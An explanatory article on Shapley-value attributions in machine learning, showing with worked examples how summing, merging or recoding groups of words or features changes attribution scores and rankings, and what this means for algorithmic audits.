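# How Feature Grouping Changes Shapley Attributions, and What That Means for Audits

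## What a Shapley attribution measures

A Shapley attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output for one input among the pieces of that input. The pieces might be the columns of a loan application or the words of a film review. A positive score means that the piece raised the output on average, and a negative score means that it lowered it. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline that the analyst chooses. The rule for computing them comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) to divide a gain that several players produce together. Machine learning researchers adopted the rule decades later, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on it to introduce the framework called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca,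 Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) reviews 41 methods of this family.

An algorithmic audit checks whether an automated system works and treats people as it should. The auditor is often someone outside the team that built the system. Auditors compute attributions because, as *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) points out, feature importance can reveal undesirable biases. For example, a large score on the postcode in a credit model is a reason to look closer.

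### Players, coalitions and the formula

A *player* is a piece of the input that receives its own attribution. A *coalition* is a subset S of the players that are present while the others are absent. The *value function* v gives the model's score, v(S), when only the players in S are present. The *reference* is the input given to the model when every player is absent. Analysts usually subtract the model's score on the reference from every score, so that v of the empty coalition is 0.

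The model's score can be any single number. For example, Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asks language models which of two flights they prefer. The score is the log-odds of the answer "A" against "B", which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

For a set N of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

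where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's *marginal contribution* to S, the change in the score when i joins. The factorials look forbidding, but they only count orders. Start from the reference, add the players one at a time until the input is complete, and note how much the score changes at the moment i arrives. There are n! possible orders, and in exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the players that come before i are those in S. The Shapley value is therefore i's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the players can be added.

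("Order" here has nothing to do with word order. The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the sequence in which the analyst restores them varies. Ordinary Shapley values credit the presence of words and give nothing to their arrangement, which is why Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, added a second set of players for the positions.)

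Take an imaginary sentiment model and the phrase "not good". Suppose that "good" alone scores +2, "not" alone scores 0, and both together score −1. Two players can arrive in two orders:

| Order of adding | Change when "good" arrives | Change when "not" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +2 | −3 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to −1, as they should. The word "good" gets +0.5, although the model rates the phrase as negative and adding the word doesn't change the model's score by half a point in either order. Its value is the average of its effects in two contexts, one where it raises the model's score and one where it lowers it. A Shapley value by itself therefore doesn't describe what a word does in the sentence as written.

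### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Shapley derived the rule from a short list of properties, now usually stated as four. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to v(N), the value of the complete input. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The *null player* property requires a score of zero for any player that never changes a coalition's value. *Linearity* requires that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. So if an auditor averages the outputs of two models, the scores for the averaged output are the averages of the two models' scores.

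Only one rule has all four properties, and writers often cite this theorem as the reason to prefer Shapley values over other attributions. But the properties determine the scores only once the set of players and the value function are fixed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the theorem for any finite set of players N and the games on that set. Lundberg and Lee's version likewise holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning that somebody has already decided what the pieces are and what input the model receives when some of them are missing. The theorem doesn't determine whether the players should be 49 words or 10 phrases, and none of the four properties links the scores from one choice to the scores from the other.

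Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make this point more harshly in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They write that the many ways of setting up the game, which give widely different results, end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem holds for each game separately, and Sundararajan and Najmi use a uniqueness result to support their own preferred version. But the theorem doesn't determine which game to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a study should report its value function and reference along with its scores.

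### How text becomes players

In a table, each column is an obvious candidate for a player. Text offers several candidates. The smallest is usually the *token*, the unit a language model processes, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Model families split text differently, so two models can receive the same sentence as different sets of tokens. Mohammadi uses words instead for this reason, and also because words are what a prompt writer can change.

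Even treating each word as a player requires rules for what counts as a word. In Mohammadi's flight question, "$200" and "5 hours" are each one player, because a value and its unit mean one thing together. A comma after a price is a separate player, as is each line break, but other punctuation stays attached to its word. Spaces are not players, because removing one would fuse the text on either side. Under these rules, the four-line question has 49 players.

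Larger units are common too. A *span* is a group of words that the analyst treats as one unit, such as "costs $200". Mosca and colleagues consider single words a restrictive choice for text because a word's contribution depends heavily on its context, and they recommend scoring phrases and sentences as well. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) allows tokens, sentences or concepts as units. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) takes the splitter as an input, so the analyst can choose the unit.

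Treating small pieces of the input as separate players sometimes produces nonsense. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of a language model that receives table rows as text, including "Age: 50". Deleting "5" leaves "Age: 0", which is a false age instead of a missing one. The method therefore treats each field's name and value together as one player. An analyst could also score the pieces separately and add up their scores, but that is a different calculation.

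### What the model sees in place of an absent player

A language model has no built-in way to mark a word as absent, so the analyst must choose what text to give it, and that choice is part of the value function. The analyst can delete the word, replace it with a placeholder such as an underscore, or substitute random tokens. Deleting every word leaves an empty prompt as the reference. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik use this reference and note that an empty string is still a valid input, to which a model gives some response. Mohammadi's main reference consists of underscores, except that absent line breaks and split-off commas are deleted, since an underscore after "$200" would fuse with the price.

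Researchers disagree about whether these substitutes distort explanations. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, replace the absent word with a dedicated mask token and hold that this removes its meaning without introducing artefacts. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists special tokens among the substitutes that can distort an explanation. Its example is an image classifier that detects a tumour in the full picture but can miss it when irrelevant parts are removed. The sceptical view looks more plausible for text as well, because a sentence with half its words masked is strange text whatever the mask, and Mohammadi accepts that a model's response to it is an extrapolation.

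For tables, the usual stand-ins for absent columns are zero, the column's average or values drawn from the training data. The *marginal* value function fills in absent columns without regard to the present ones, while the *conditional* value function fills them in based on the present ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the columns are statistically independent. The difference matters for the null-player property, which concerns v and not the model. Suppose a credit model uses income and ignores postcode. Under the conditional value function, postcode changes v because it carries information about income, so it can receive a score. Sundararajan and Najmi criticise giving credit to a feature that the model never references.

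### Exact and sampled scores

With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten players form 1,024, few enough for an analyst to run the model on every one and compute the Shapley values exactly. Mohammadi's 49 players form about 563 trillion, so long inputs need an estimate. The simplest method follows the definition by drawing random orders, adding the players one by one in each order, and averaging how much each player changes the output. Mohammadi draws 1,000 orders, which takes up to 50,000 prompts for a single question.

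Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP computes the same quantity by regression. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros (present or absent) and fits a linear model to the scores, with one coefficient per player. The coefficients are the Shapley values if each coalition of size s among n players has weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the largest weights. With ten players, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. According to *RelShap* (2026), the standard code evaluates every coalition when the budget allows and samples otherwise. *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists several techniques that later estimators use to reduce the noise, such as pairing each sampled coalition with its complement.

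Mohammadi measured the error from sampling orders on a ten-player game with a known exact answer. The largest error in any player's score was 0.21 log-odds after 100 orders, 0.071 after 1,000 and 0.025 after 10,000, so using a hundred times as many orders cut the error to roughly a tenth. Checking that the scores add up can't replace this comparison, because the changes within any single order already sum to v(N), and even a very noisy estimate passes.

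If a model's answers are random draws, the same coalition can score differently each time it is evaluated, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik show that efficiency may then fail. Storing each answer and reusing it restores efficiency. A method labelled "Shapley" may also compute a different quantity. The procedure in *TokenSHAP* takes the average score of the sampled prompts that contain a token and subtracts the average score of those that don't. If applied to all coalitions, this procedure gives the Banzhaf value, a related index that weights every coalition equally and generally differs from the Shapley value when there are three or more players.

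### Rankings, left-out effects and shares

Most readers of an audit look at which players rank highest, not at the raw scores. The ranking usually uses absolute scores, so a large negative score counts as much as a large positive one. In the example, "not" (1.5) ranks above "good" (0.5).

A simpler measure of importance is the *left-out effect*, v(N) − v(N without i), which is how much the score drops when player i is removed from the complete input. It takes only one extra run of the model per player. For "not good", the left-out effects are −3 for "not" and −1 for "good". They sum to −4 although the total is −1, and the effect for "good" is negative although its Shapley value is positive. When words are redundant, the left-out effects can instead sum to less than the total. If either of two words alone scores 2 and both together also score 2, both left-out effects are zero, while each word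 has a Shapley value of 1.

Real prompts show similar gaps. In Mohammadi's flight question, the "$350" price of flight B had a Shapley value of −0.03 log-odds for the model Muse Glimmer, but a left-out effect of +1.50. The Shapley value also averages over prompts that are missing most of the other words, where a price means little on its own. The left-out effect shows how much the model's answer to the prompt as written depends on one part of it, while the Shapley value gives that part's share of the total.

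Auditors often want one number for a whole class of players, such as all the prices and travel times. The *attribution share* of a class is the sum of its players' absolute scores divided by the sum of all players' absolute scores. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. In "not good", the share of "good" is 0.5 out of 2, or 25%.

For Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the two prices and two travel times had a share of 11.2%. They are 4 of the 49 players, so their share would be 8.2% if every player's score were the same size. Splitting each of the four values into two players would raise that equal-size figure to 8 out of 53, or 15.1%, regardless of what any model answers.

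## Three operations that are all called grouping

An auditor who has a score for every word of a message can get a score for a phrase in three ways. The auditor can add up the scores of the words in the phrase, recompute the Shapley values with the phrase as a single player, or rewrite the input so that the phrase takes up a single slot. People call all three "grouping", but they are different calculations and often give different numbers.

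A small example shows how the three operations differ. Suppose a spam filter gives the message "free gift card" a score of 1, or 0 if any of the three words is missing. An auditor replaces each missing word with an underscore. In any order of adding the words, the score rises from 0 to 1 when the last word is added. Each word comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The auditor wants a score for "gift card".

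### Summing and merging

*Summing* computes the Shapley values of the fine players and then adds them up within each group, so a group G gets Σ φᵢ(v) over the players i in G. The score of each word stays the same. Here "gift card" gets 2/3 and "free" keeps its 1/3. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) calls this "post-grouped Shapley".

*Merging* means making each group one player before computing anything. Let P be a partition of the words, so that every word belongs to exactly one group. A coalition T is now a set of groups, and its value is

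v_P(T) = v(the union of the groups in T),

which is the model's score when every word of every group in T is present and all other words are absent. The Shapley formula then applies as before, with the number of groups in place of the number of words. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, work through a case with five elements in the groups {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. With v(∅) = 0, the score of {1} is

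⅓ v(1) + ⅙ [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)] + ⅙ [v(1,4,5) − v(4,5)] + ⅓ [v(1,2,3,4,5) − v(2,3,4,5)].

Five separate players would form 32 coalitions. The merged game uses only 8 of them, and none of the 8 contains element 2 without element 3.

In the spam example, merging leaves two players, "free" and "gift card". Each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. The model still gives every text the same score, but merging ignores the texts that split the phrase, such as "free gift _". The attribution for "free" rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the auditor regrouped only the other two words. "Gift card" ranks above "free" after summing, but the two tie after merging.

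### Recoding and relabelling

*Recoding* changes the value function itself by changing how the input or a feature's absence is represented. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) separates two choices in any removal-based method: how to remove a feature's information from the model, and how to summarise each feature's influence on the results. Recoding can change the removal rule, which summing and merging leave unchanged.

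An auditor can easily recode by accident, for example by merging "gift card" and replacing the phrase with one underscore instead of two. The reference is then "_ _" instead of "_ _ _", which is a different text to a language model. Suppose the filter gives both "_ _" and "free _" a score of 0.2. That leaves only 0.8 to divide. If "free" arrives first, it adds nothing and "gift card" adds 0.8. If "gift card" arrives first, it lowers the score by 0.2 (because "_ gift card" still scores 0) and "free" then adds 1.

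| What the auditor does | "free" | "gift card" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums the word scores | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Merges "gift" and "card", keeping two underscores | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Merges them and uses one underscore | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The 0.2 is invented, and a real filter might treat the two references alike. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) defines an absent player as one replaced with something "that cannot affect the outcome". With such a substitute, one underscore would give the same result as two. But real placeholders are text, and the only way to find out whether their number matters is to run the model on both versions.

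*Relabelling* is much milder because it changes only which scores count towards a category. Mohammadi's attribute share for the flight question counts the two prices and the two travel times. Another auditor might add "costs" to the category because it also describes the product. This can only raise the share, since absolute scores are never negative, but the model, the players and the 49 scores stay the same.

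These operations differ in what a reader needs to redo the calculation. Published word scores are enough for summing or relabelling. Merging requires the model's scores for the coalitions that keep each group whole, which an analyst who only sampled random orders may not have. Recoding the input generally requires new runs of the model.

### Rival scores for a group

Game theorists have proposed several ways to value a group, and their names are easy to confuse. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) merges only the group being assessed and leaves all other players as individuals. Marichal and colleagues had defined the same score in 2007 as a "generalized Shapley value". Kwon and colleagues' "group Shapley value", which they take from Gul (1989), merges every group in a partition at once, as does groupShapley.

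This difference matters when the text contains other phrases. Suppose a filter triggers only when four words are all present. If the auditor merges only the first two words into a phrase, there are three players and the phrase gets 1/3. If the auditor also merges the remaining two, there are two players and the first phrase gets 1/2. A merged score therefore depends on how the rest of the text is divided, so an audit that reports one has to give the whole partition.

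Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, propose another way to value a group. They remove its members one at a time and add up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. The total, which they call the *Union Shapley value*, doesn't depend on the order of removal. In the spam example, if we remove "gift" first, it contributes 1/3. The remaining words score nothing without it, so "card" contributes 0 and the phrase gets 1/3.

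These scores serve different purposes. Flores and colleagues want to help a decision maker outside the game pick a good group, as when police decide which members of a criminal network to feed false information. Kwon and colleagues want to divide the difference between two economies among groups of parameters in an economic model. Jullum and colleagues want explanations that people can compute and read when a model has hundreds of inputs.

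The Union Shapley value is meant for finding the group whose removal does the most damage. In Kępczyński and Skibski's example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and nobody produces anything otherwise. Summing gives {A, B} and {A, C} a score of 1 each, as does merging only the pair in question. But removing A and C destroys both units, while removing A and B destroys only one, so the Union Shapley value is higher for {A, C}, at 1, than for {A, B}, at 1/2.

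(An auditor who only wants to know how much the prompt as written depends on a phrase doesn't need any of this, since the phrase's left-out effect is enough.)

### The axioms that divide them

When a group has one member, the sum, the Union Shapley value and the merged score of Flores and colleagues all equal that member's ordinary Shapley value. (Merging every group in a partition can change a single member's score, as when "free" went from 1/3 to 1/2.) For larger groups, the three scores can differ. Flores and colleagues derive their score from four properties, and only one of them separates it from the sum. That property fixes what a group of c players is worth when the game needs all n players to produce anything. They set this worth to 1/(n − c + 1) because they count a group acting together as one player. They compare this to a vote that needs every party's consent, where a party with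 many seats has no more power than a party with few. They then show that if the worth is set to c/n instead and the other three properties stay, the only possible score is the sum of the individual Shapley values.

Kępczyński and Skibski get a similar result that covers the Union Shapley value too. They list six conditions that all three scores meet, and then add one more condition to single out each score:

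| Score | Extra condition | c of n players, all needed | "gift card" | 10 words of 49, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Group Proportionality | c/n | 2/3 | 0.204 |
| Merged value (one group merged) | Dummy Coalition | 1/(n − c + 1) | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| Union Shapley value | Group Equality | 1/n | 1/3 | 0.020 |

*Group Proportionality* requires that a group's score be proportional to its size in a game where the total is zero unless every player takes part. This makes sense if the score is a reward and each member earns a share. *Group Equality* requires that all groups get the same score in that game, because removing any group, large or small, brings the total to zero.

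*Dummy Coalition* requires that if a group, as a whole, always adds the same amount to any coalition of outsiders, the group's score must be that amount. For example, suppose the first word of a phrase raises the model's score by 1 whenever a certain word outside the phrase is present, the second word of the phrase cancels the rise, and nothing else affects the score. The phrase as a whole never changes the model's score, so its merged score is 0. But the first word has a Shapley value of 1/6 and the second has −1/3, which sum to −1/6, and the Union Shapley value is +1/6. An auditor who reads the sum as the effect of the phrase would wrongly conclude that the phrase lowers the model's score.

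### Is one of them the correct group score?

Jullum and colleagues see "no reason to prefer" summing the Shapley values of individual features, because the sums aren't proper Shapley values and take longer to compute. Their point about time is strong, since merging 50 features into five groups shrinks the calculation by a factor of more than 10¹³.

Kwon and colleagues' point about properness depends on which units are treated as the players. They restate the four Shapley properties for groups and note that, for a given partition, only the merged scores satisfy all four. The sums violate symmetry between groups, because "free" and "gift card" contribute equally as units but summing gives one twice as much as the other. However, the word scores being summed satisfy all four properties at the word level. Calling that the wrong level assumes that the phrases are the players, which is the question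 at issue.

Tables with categorical columns provide a better argument for merging. Many models can't read a column such as a car's colour directly, so programmers use one-hot encoding, which replaces it with one column per colour, holding a 1 for the car's own colour and a 0 for the rest. As *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out, this changes the number of players. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) proves that the merged score of the encoded columns equals the score of the original column, while the sum of their separate scores generally doesn't. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the separate scores a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value instead. The Owen value is compatible with merging, since it first divides the credit among merged groups,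 and its scores within a group add up to the merged score.

The argument for merging works here because the separate columns came from one original column. Their values also can't vary independently. If a red car is compared with a blue reference car, and the "red" column is present while the "blue" column is absent, the model receives a 1 in both, so the car is red and blue at once. If only the "blue" column is present, the car has no colour. Separate scores average over such cars, which merging never produces.

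Most phrases aren't like the colour columns. "Gift" and "card" can each occur without the other, and merging them wouldn't restore an original variable. A few pieces of text are, such as the digits of an age, where deleting one digit leaves a different age. Merging is the better choice for those, for the same reason. For other phrases, the axioms don't determine whether to sum or merge. The sum is the total credit the words get when each can be removed separately, and the merged score is the credit the phrase gets when it can only be removed whole. An auditor may have good reason to want either.

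### Many Shapley values for one prediction

One model and one input can have many Shapley values, and the choice of a group score is part of this wider problem. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the same structure as the spam filter. A model multiplies three numbers, all equal to 1, and the reference sets all three to 0. Each number gets 1/3. Deep SHAP, which runs the Shapley calculation through a neural network layer by layer, can give different scores. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 to each of the others. If the network starts with x₂ and x₃, x₁ gets the 1/2. Both networks compute the same product, and Sundararajan and Najmi object that the scores shouldn't depend on how the network orders the multiplications, which seems right. An auditor who merges two words also gives 1/2 to the remaining word,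 but the auditor chose the pair and can explain the choice.

Splitting a feature can also change its score, even when the auditor adds the pieces back together. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the cube of x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero. The total is 216, and the Shapley values are 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. With the same model, input and reference, an auditor could instead divide each number into many equal steps, treat each step as a player, and sum the scores of the steps for each number. As the steps get smaller, the sums approach 180 and 36, which are the scores given by Integrated Gradients, another attribution method.

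Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, draw a more constructive lesson from this multiplicity. They argue that an attribution explains why the model gave this output *instead of* the output for some reference, so changing the reference changes the question being answered. They tested this on a model that predicts loan defaults, using a high-income applicant with a score of 0.28 whom the model would reject. When the reference was all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the reference was only the applicants whom the model would accept, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The choice of reference would therefore not change an auditor's conclusion about which feature mattered most, but it would change the conclusion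 about whether income played any part.

How much credit "card" earns as a separate word and how much "gift card" earns as a unit are different questions, so their correct answers don't contradict each other. Merrick and Taly make the same point about references rather than players.

An auditor needs a reason for asking one question rather than another, preferably one settled before the scores are in. Without one, somebody could choose between two correct scores for "gift card" in the spam filter, reporting 1/3 to make it look unimportant or 2/3 to make it look decisive. Merrick and Taly want people to choose references deliberately and to suit the case at hand. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example. Someone who has been refused a loan can get a diploma but can't become younger, so a useful reference has the applicant's own age, and all the credit then goes to things the applicant could change.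 They admit that sometimes no reference is clearly better than the others. Jullum and colleagues likewise know of no gold standard for choosing groups, and they suggest that it may help to explain one prediction under several groupings.

Mohammadi chooses the players to fit the question. To compare the effect of a prompt's wording with that of a real price change, Mohammadi treats each edit as a player: replacing "Flight" with "Option", replacing a comma with a semicolon, or changing a price. To measure how much each part of a single prompt contributes to the answer, Mohammadi treats each word as a player instead. No edit changes the travel times, so the edit scores can't show how much the model relied on them. The word scores, in turn, can't show what would happen if "Flight" became "Option".

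## Why merging players changes the scores

The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the players that produce it. In the spam filter, merging "gift" and "card" into one player left fewer players to share the effect they produce jointly with "free", so the attribution of "free" rose.

### Writing the score as a sum of interactions

An *interaction* is the part of the score that appears only when a given set of players is present together. For a set T, it is

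m(T) = v(T) − Σ m(R),

where the sum runs over every smaller non-empty set R inside T. A single player's interaction is just its score when no other player is present. Game theorists call m(T) the *Harsanyi dividend*. In the "not good" example, "good" alone scored +2, "not" alone scored 0, and the two together scored −1. So m is 2 for "good", 0 for "not", and −1 − 2 − 0 = −3 for the pair.

Moving the sum to the other side gives

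v(S) = Σ m(T), over every non-empty set T inside S.

Every value function has this form, so writing a model's score this way assumes nothing about how the model works.

The next step is to find each player's share of one interaction. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) derives it from the axioms. Imagine a game that scores m(T) when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the score, so the null player property gives them nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to m(T). Each member therefore gets m(T)/|T|. The full game is a sum of such games, so by linearity

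φᵢ = Σ m(T)/|T|, over every set T that contains i.

For "good" this gives 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, and for "not" it gives −1.5, as before. (Averaging over orders leads to the same place. An interaction appears when the last member of T arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last.)

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules that divide each interaction among the players in it, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. The Shapley value is the rule in this family that weights those players equally. A comma gets the same share of an interaction as a paragraph does, so the scores depend on how the auditor counts the players.

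### The gap between merging and summing

Now suppose the auditor divides the players into groups and merges each group into a single player. An interaction T touches a group if they have at least one player in common, and T appears in the merged game once every group it touches is present. Let b(T) be the number of groups that T touches. The interaction still has the value m(T), but b(T) groups now share it instead of |T| players. A merged group G therefore gets m(T)/b(T) from each interaction that touches it.

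Summing the fine scores gives a different share. Each member of G that belongs to T gets m(T)/|T|, and there are |T ∩ G| of them, so together they get m(T) · |T ∩ G|/|T|. Subtracting the summed score from the merged score leaves

gap(G) = Σ m(T) × [ 1/b(T) − |T ∩ G|/|T| ],

where the sum runs over every T that touches G.

The bracket compares two ways of dividing an interaction. The first fraction is an equal share among the groups that T touches, and the second is G's share when the interaction is split equally among T's members. If the interaction is positive, merging lowers G's credit when G has more members in T than the average group T touches, and raises it when G has fewer. An interaction that lies wholly inside G contributes nothing to the gap, since G gets all of it either way. For any single interaction, the brackets of all the groups sum to zero, so merging moves credit between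 groups without changing the total.

The spam filter for "free gift card" has a single interaction, with value 1, among all three words. After the auditor merges "gift card", the interaction touches two groups. This changes the total for "gift card" by 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 and the score for "free" by 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6. When an auditor merges only one group G, b(T) is |T| − |T ∩ G| + 1 for each interaction T that touches G, which agrees with the weight Kępczyński and Skibski give.

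*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) traces the same mismatch to interactions that contain some but not all of a group's members. That explanation holds for the group score the paper proposes, which counts only interactions containing the whole group and gives the group |G|/|T| of each, but it doesn't hold for merged Shapley values. The spam filter's one interaction contains all of "gift card", so the paper's score for the phrase is 2/3, the same as the sum of the two words' scores, but the merged score is 1/2. If the filter had an interaction between "free" and "gift" only, merging "gift card" would leave the phrase's share of it at 1/2, although the interaction contains only part of the phrase. To find out whether merging will change a Shapley score, an auditor can use the gap formula instead of checking for interactions that contain only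 part of the group.

### A reversal between two words that nobody regrouped

Suppose a fraud filter adds 3 to a message's score when "urgent" (j), "wire" (g₁) and "transfer" (g₂) are all present. It also adds 1.2 when "lottery" (k) is present, whatever else the message contains. The auditor merges "wire" and "transfer" into a single player.

| Player | Separate words | After merging g₁ and g₂ |
|---|---|---|
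| j ("urgent") | 1 | 1.5 |
| g₁ and g₂ ("wire transfer") | 1 each, 2 in total | 1.5 |
| k ("lottery") | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The merger moves j above k in the ranking, even though the auditor changed neither word and the filter gives every message the same score as before. The interaction involving j was split among three players and is now split between two, so j's share grows. Because k has no interactions, its score stays the same.

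The reversal occurs over a range of values. If the merged phrase has g words, merging raises j's score from 3/(g + 1) to 3/2, so the ranking of j and k flips whenever k's own effect lies between those two values. That range is 1 to 1.5 for a two-word phrase and 0.3 to 1.5 for a nine-word phrase, so longer phrases leave much more room for reversals.

Merging other players changes the share of an interaction T that goes to a player that stays single, from m(T)/|T| to m(T)/b(T). Since T can't touch more groups than it has members, this share grows or stays the same size. But positive and negative shares can grow by different factors, which can change the sign of the player's score. Suppose that j and a together add 1, while j, b and c together subtract 1.2. The score of j is 1/2 − 1.2/3 = +0.1. If the auditor merges b and c, it becomes 1/2 − 1.2/2 = −0.1. An audit that reports only whether j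 pushed the output up or down would then give the opposite result because the auditor merged two other words.

### Words and tokens

The formula also applies to splitting a player, because a word is itself a merged group of tokens. Suppose a model's score is 1 when a certain word and one partner word are both present, and 0 otherwise. With each word as a single player, both get 1/2. Suppose the tokenizer then splits the first word into three tokens, and the score is 1 only if all three tokens and the partner are present. Each of the four players now gets 1/4, so the first word's tokens total 3/4, three times the partner's score.

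Zheng and colleagues use the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside". Some analysts would treat "raining" as one player, and others would split it into "rain" and "-ing". Suppose the model detects heavy rain only when the whole idiom is present. If the players are words, "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" get 1/4 each. If the players are tokens, "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs" get 1/5 each, so the two parts of "raining" add up to 2/5, twice the score of "cats".

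A word's total depends more on how many of its tokens the interaction involves than on how many tokens it has. If the first two of the three tokens are enough for the model to respond as it does to the whole word, the third is a null player and the word's total is 2/3. If the first token alone is enough, the total stays at 1/2. With r essential tokens and one partner, the total is r/(r + 1).

Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so when every token is essential, summing token scores favours rare words over the common words they interact with. Summing can also distort comparisons between models. If two models' tokenizers split a word differently, an auditor who sums token scores could find that one model relies on the word more, even if both models give the same output for every text made of whole words.

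### Redundant pieces

In these examples the score requires every piece, but splitting can also raise a word's total when the pieces are substitutes for each other. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", also from Zheng and colleagues, either adjective is enough to produce the negative sentiment. They prove that the Shapley value also divides this kind of either-or effect equally. In each ordering of the players, the first substitute added gets all the credit.

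Suppose either a word or its partner alone is enough to bring the score to 1, so each gets 1/2. If the word is split into three pieces, any one of which is enough, there are four players equally likely to come first, so the three pieces get 3/4 in total.

The combination of the two patterns is what decides. The table gives the total for a word in three pieces, which gets 1/2 as a single player in every case:

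| | All three pieces are necessary | Any one piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The score requires both the word and its partner | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Either the word or its partner is enough | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In the top right cell, the partner completes the combination whenever at least one piece arrives before it. This happens in three quarters of the orders, so the pieces together get only 1/4. In the bottom left cell, the word gets the credit only if all three of its pieces arrive before the partner, which happens in a quarter of the orders. In this small example, splitting raises the word's score when its pieces relate to each other in the same way that the word relates to its partner, and lowers it otherwise.

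The top right cell should worry auditors who look for sensitive information. Suppose a document mentions an applicant's nationality three times, any one mention is enough to convey it, and nationality and job type affect the score only in combination. If each mention is a separate player, nationality gets 1/4 of the credit in total and job type gets 3/4. If the auditor merges the mentions, each gets 1/2.

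### Splitting and merging in voting games

Political scientists and economists have studied this as the "paradox of size" in voting. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition scores 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley value of such a game is a standard measure of voting power, called the Shapley–Shubik index. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, consider three voters of weight 2, one of whom splits into two voters of weight 1:

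| Quota | Power before the split | Combined power of the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Reading the same numbers from right to left gives the effect of merging the two small voters. Their combined power falls under the first quota, rises under the second and does not change under the third.

Before the split, the quotas of 6 and 5 produce the same game, since all three voters must agree in both. The scores of the three whole voters are therefore not enough to predict the effect of splitting a voter. The quotas give different results only for coalitions that contain just one half of the split voter. With a quota of 6, the other two voters need both halves to win, while with a quota of 5 they need only one.

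With a quota of 4, the split leaves the voter's combined score unchanged. Before the split, each pair of voters has an interaction of 1, and all three together have an interaction of −2. The split raises the voter's share of each of its two pair interactions from 1/2 to 2/3, which adds 1/3 to its score in total. It also raises the voter's share of the three-way interaction from 1/3 to 1/2, which subtracts 1/3 because that interaction is negative.

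Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with n players, splitting in two can at most double a voter's power, but can cut it by a factor that grows in proportion to n. They also show that deciding whether a voter can gain power by splitting is NP-hard. No known method is fast for all such games, although efficient methods exist when the weights are not too large. So even someone who knows the complete voting rule may have no quick way to predict whether a split will raise or lower a voter's power.

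The doubling limit doesn't apply to language models. It depends on the fact that an extra player in a voting game never turns a win into a loss, but an extra word can easily lower a model's score. The Shapley scores of the words in a phrase can therefore sum to zero even when the merged phrase's score is far from zero.

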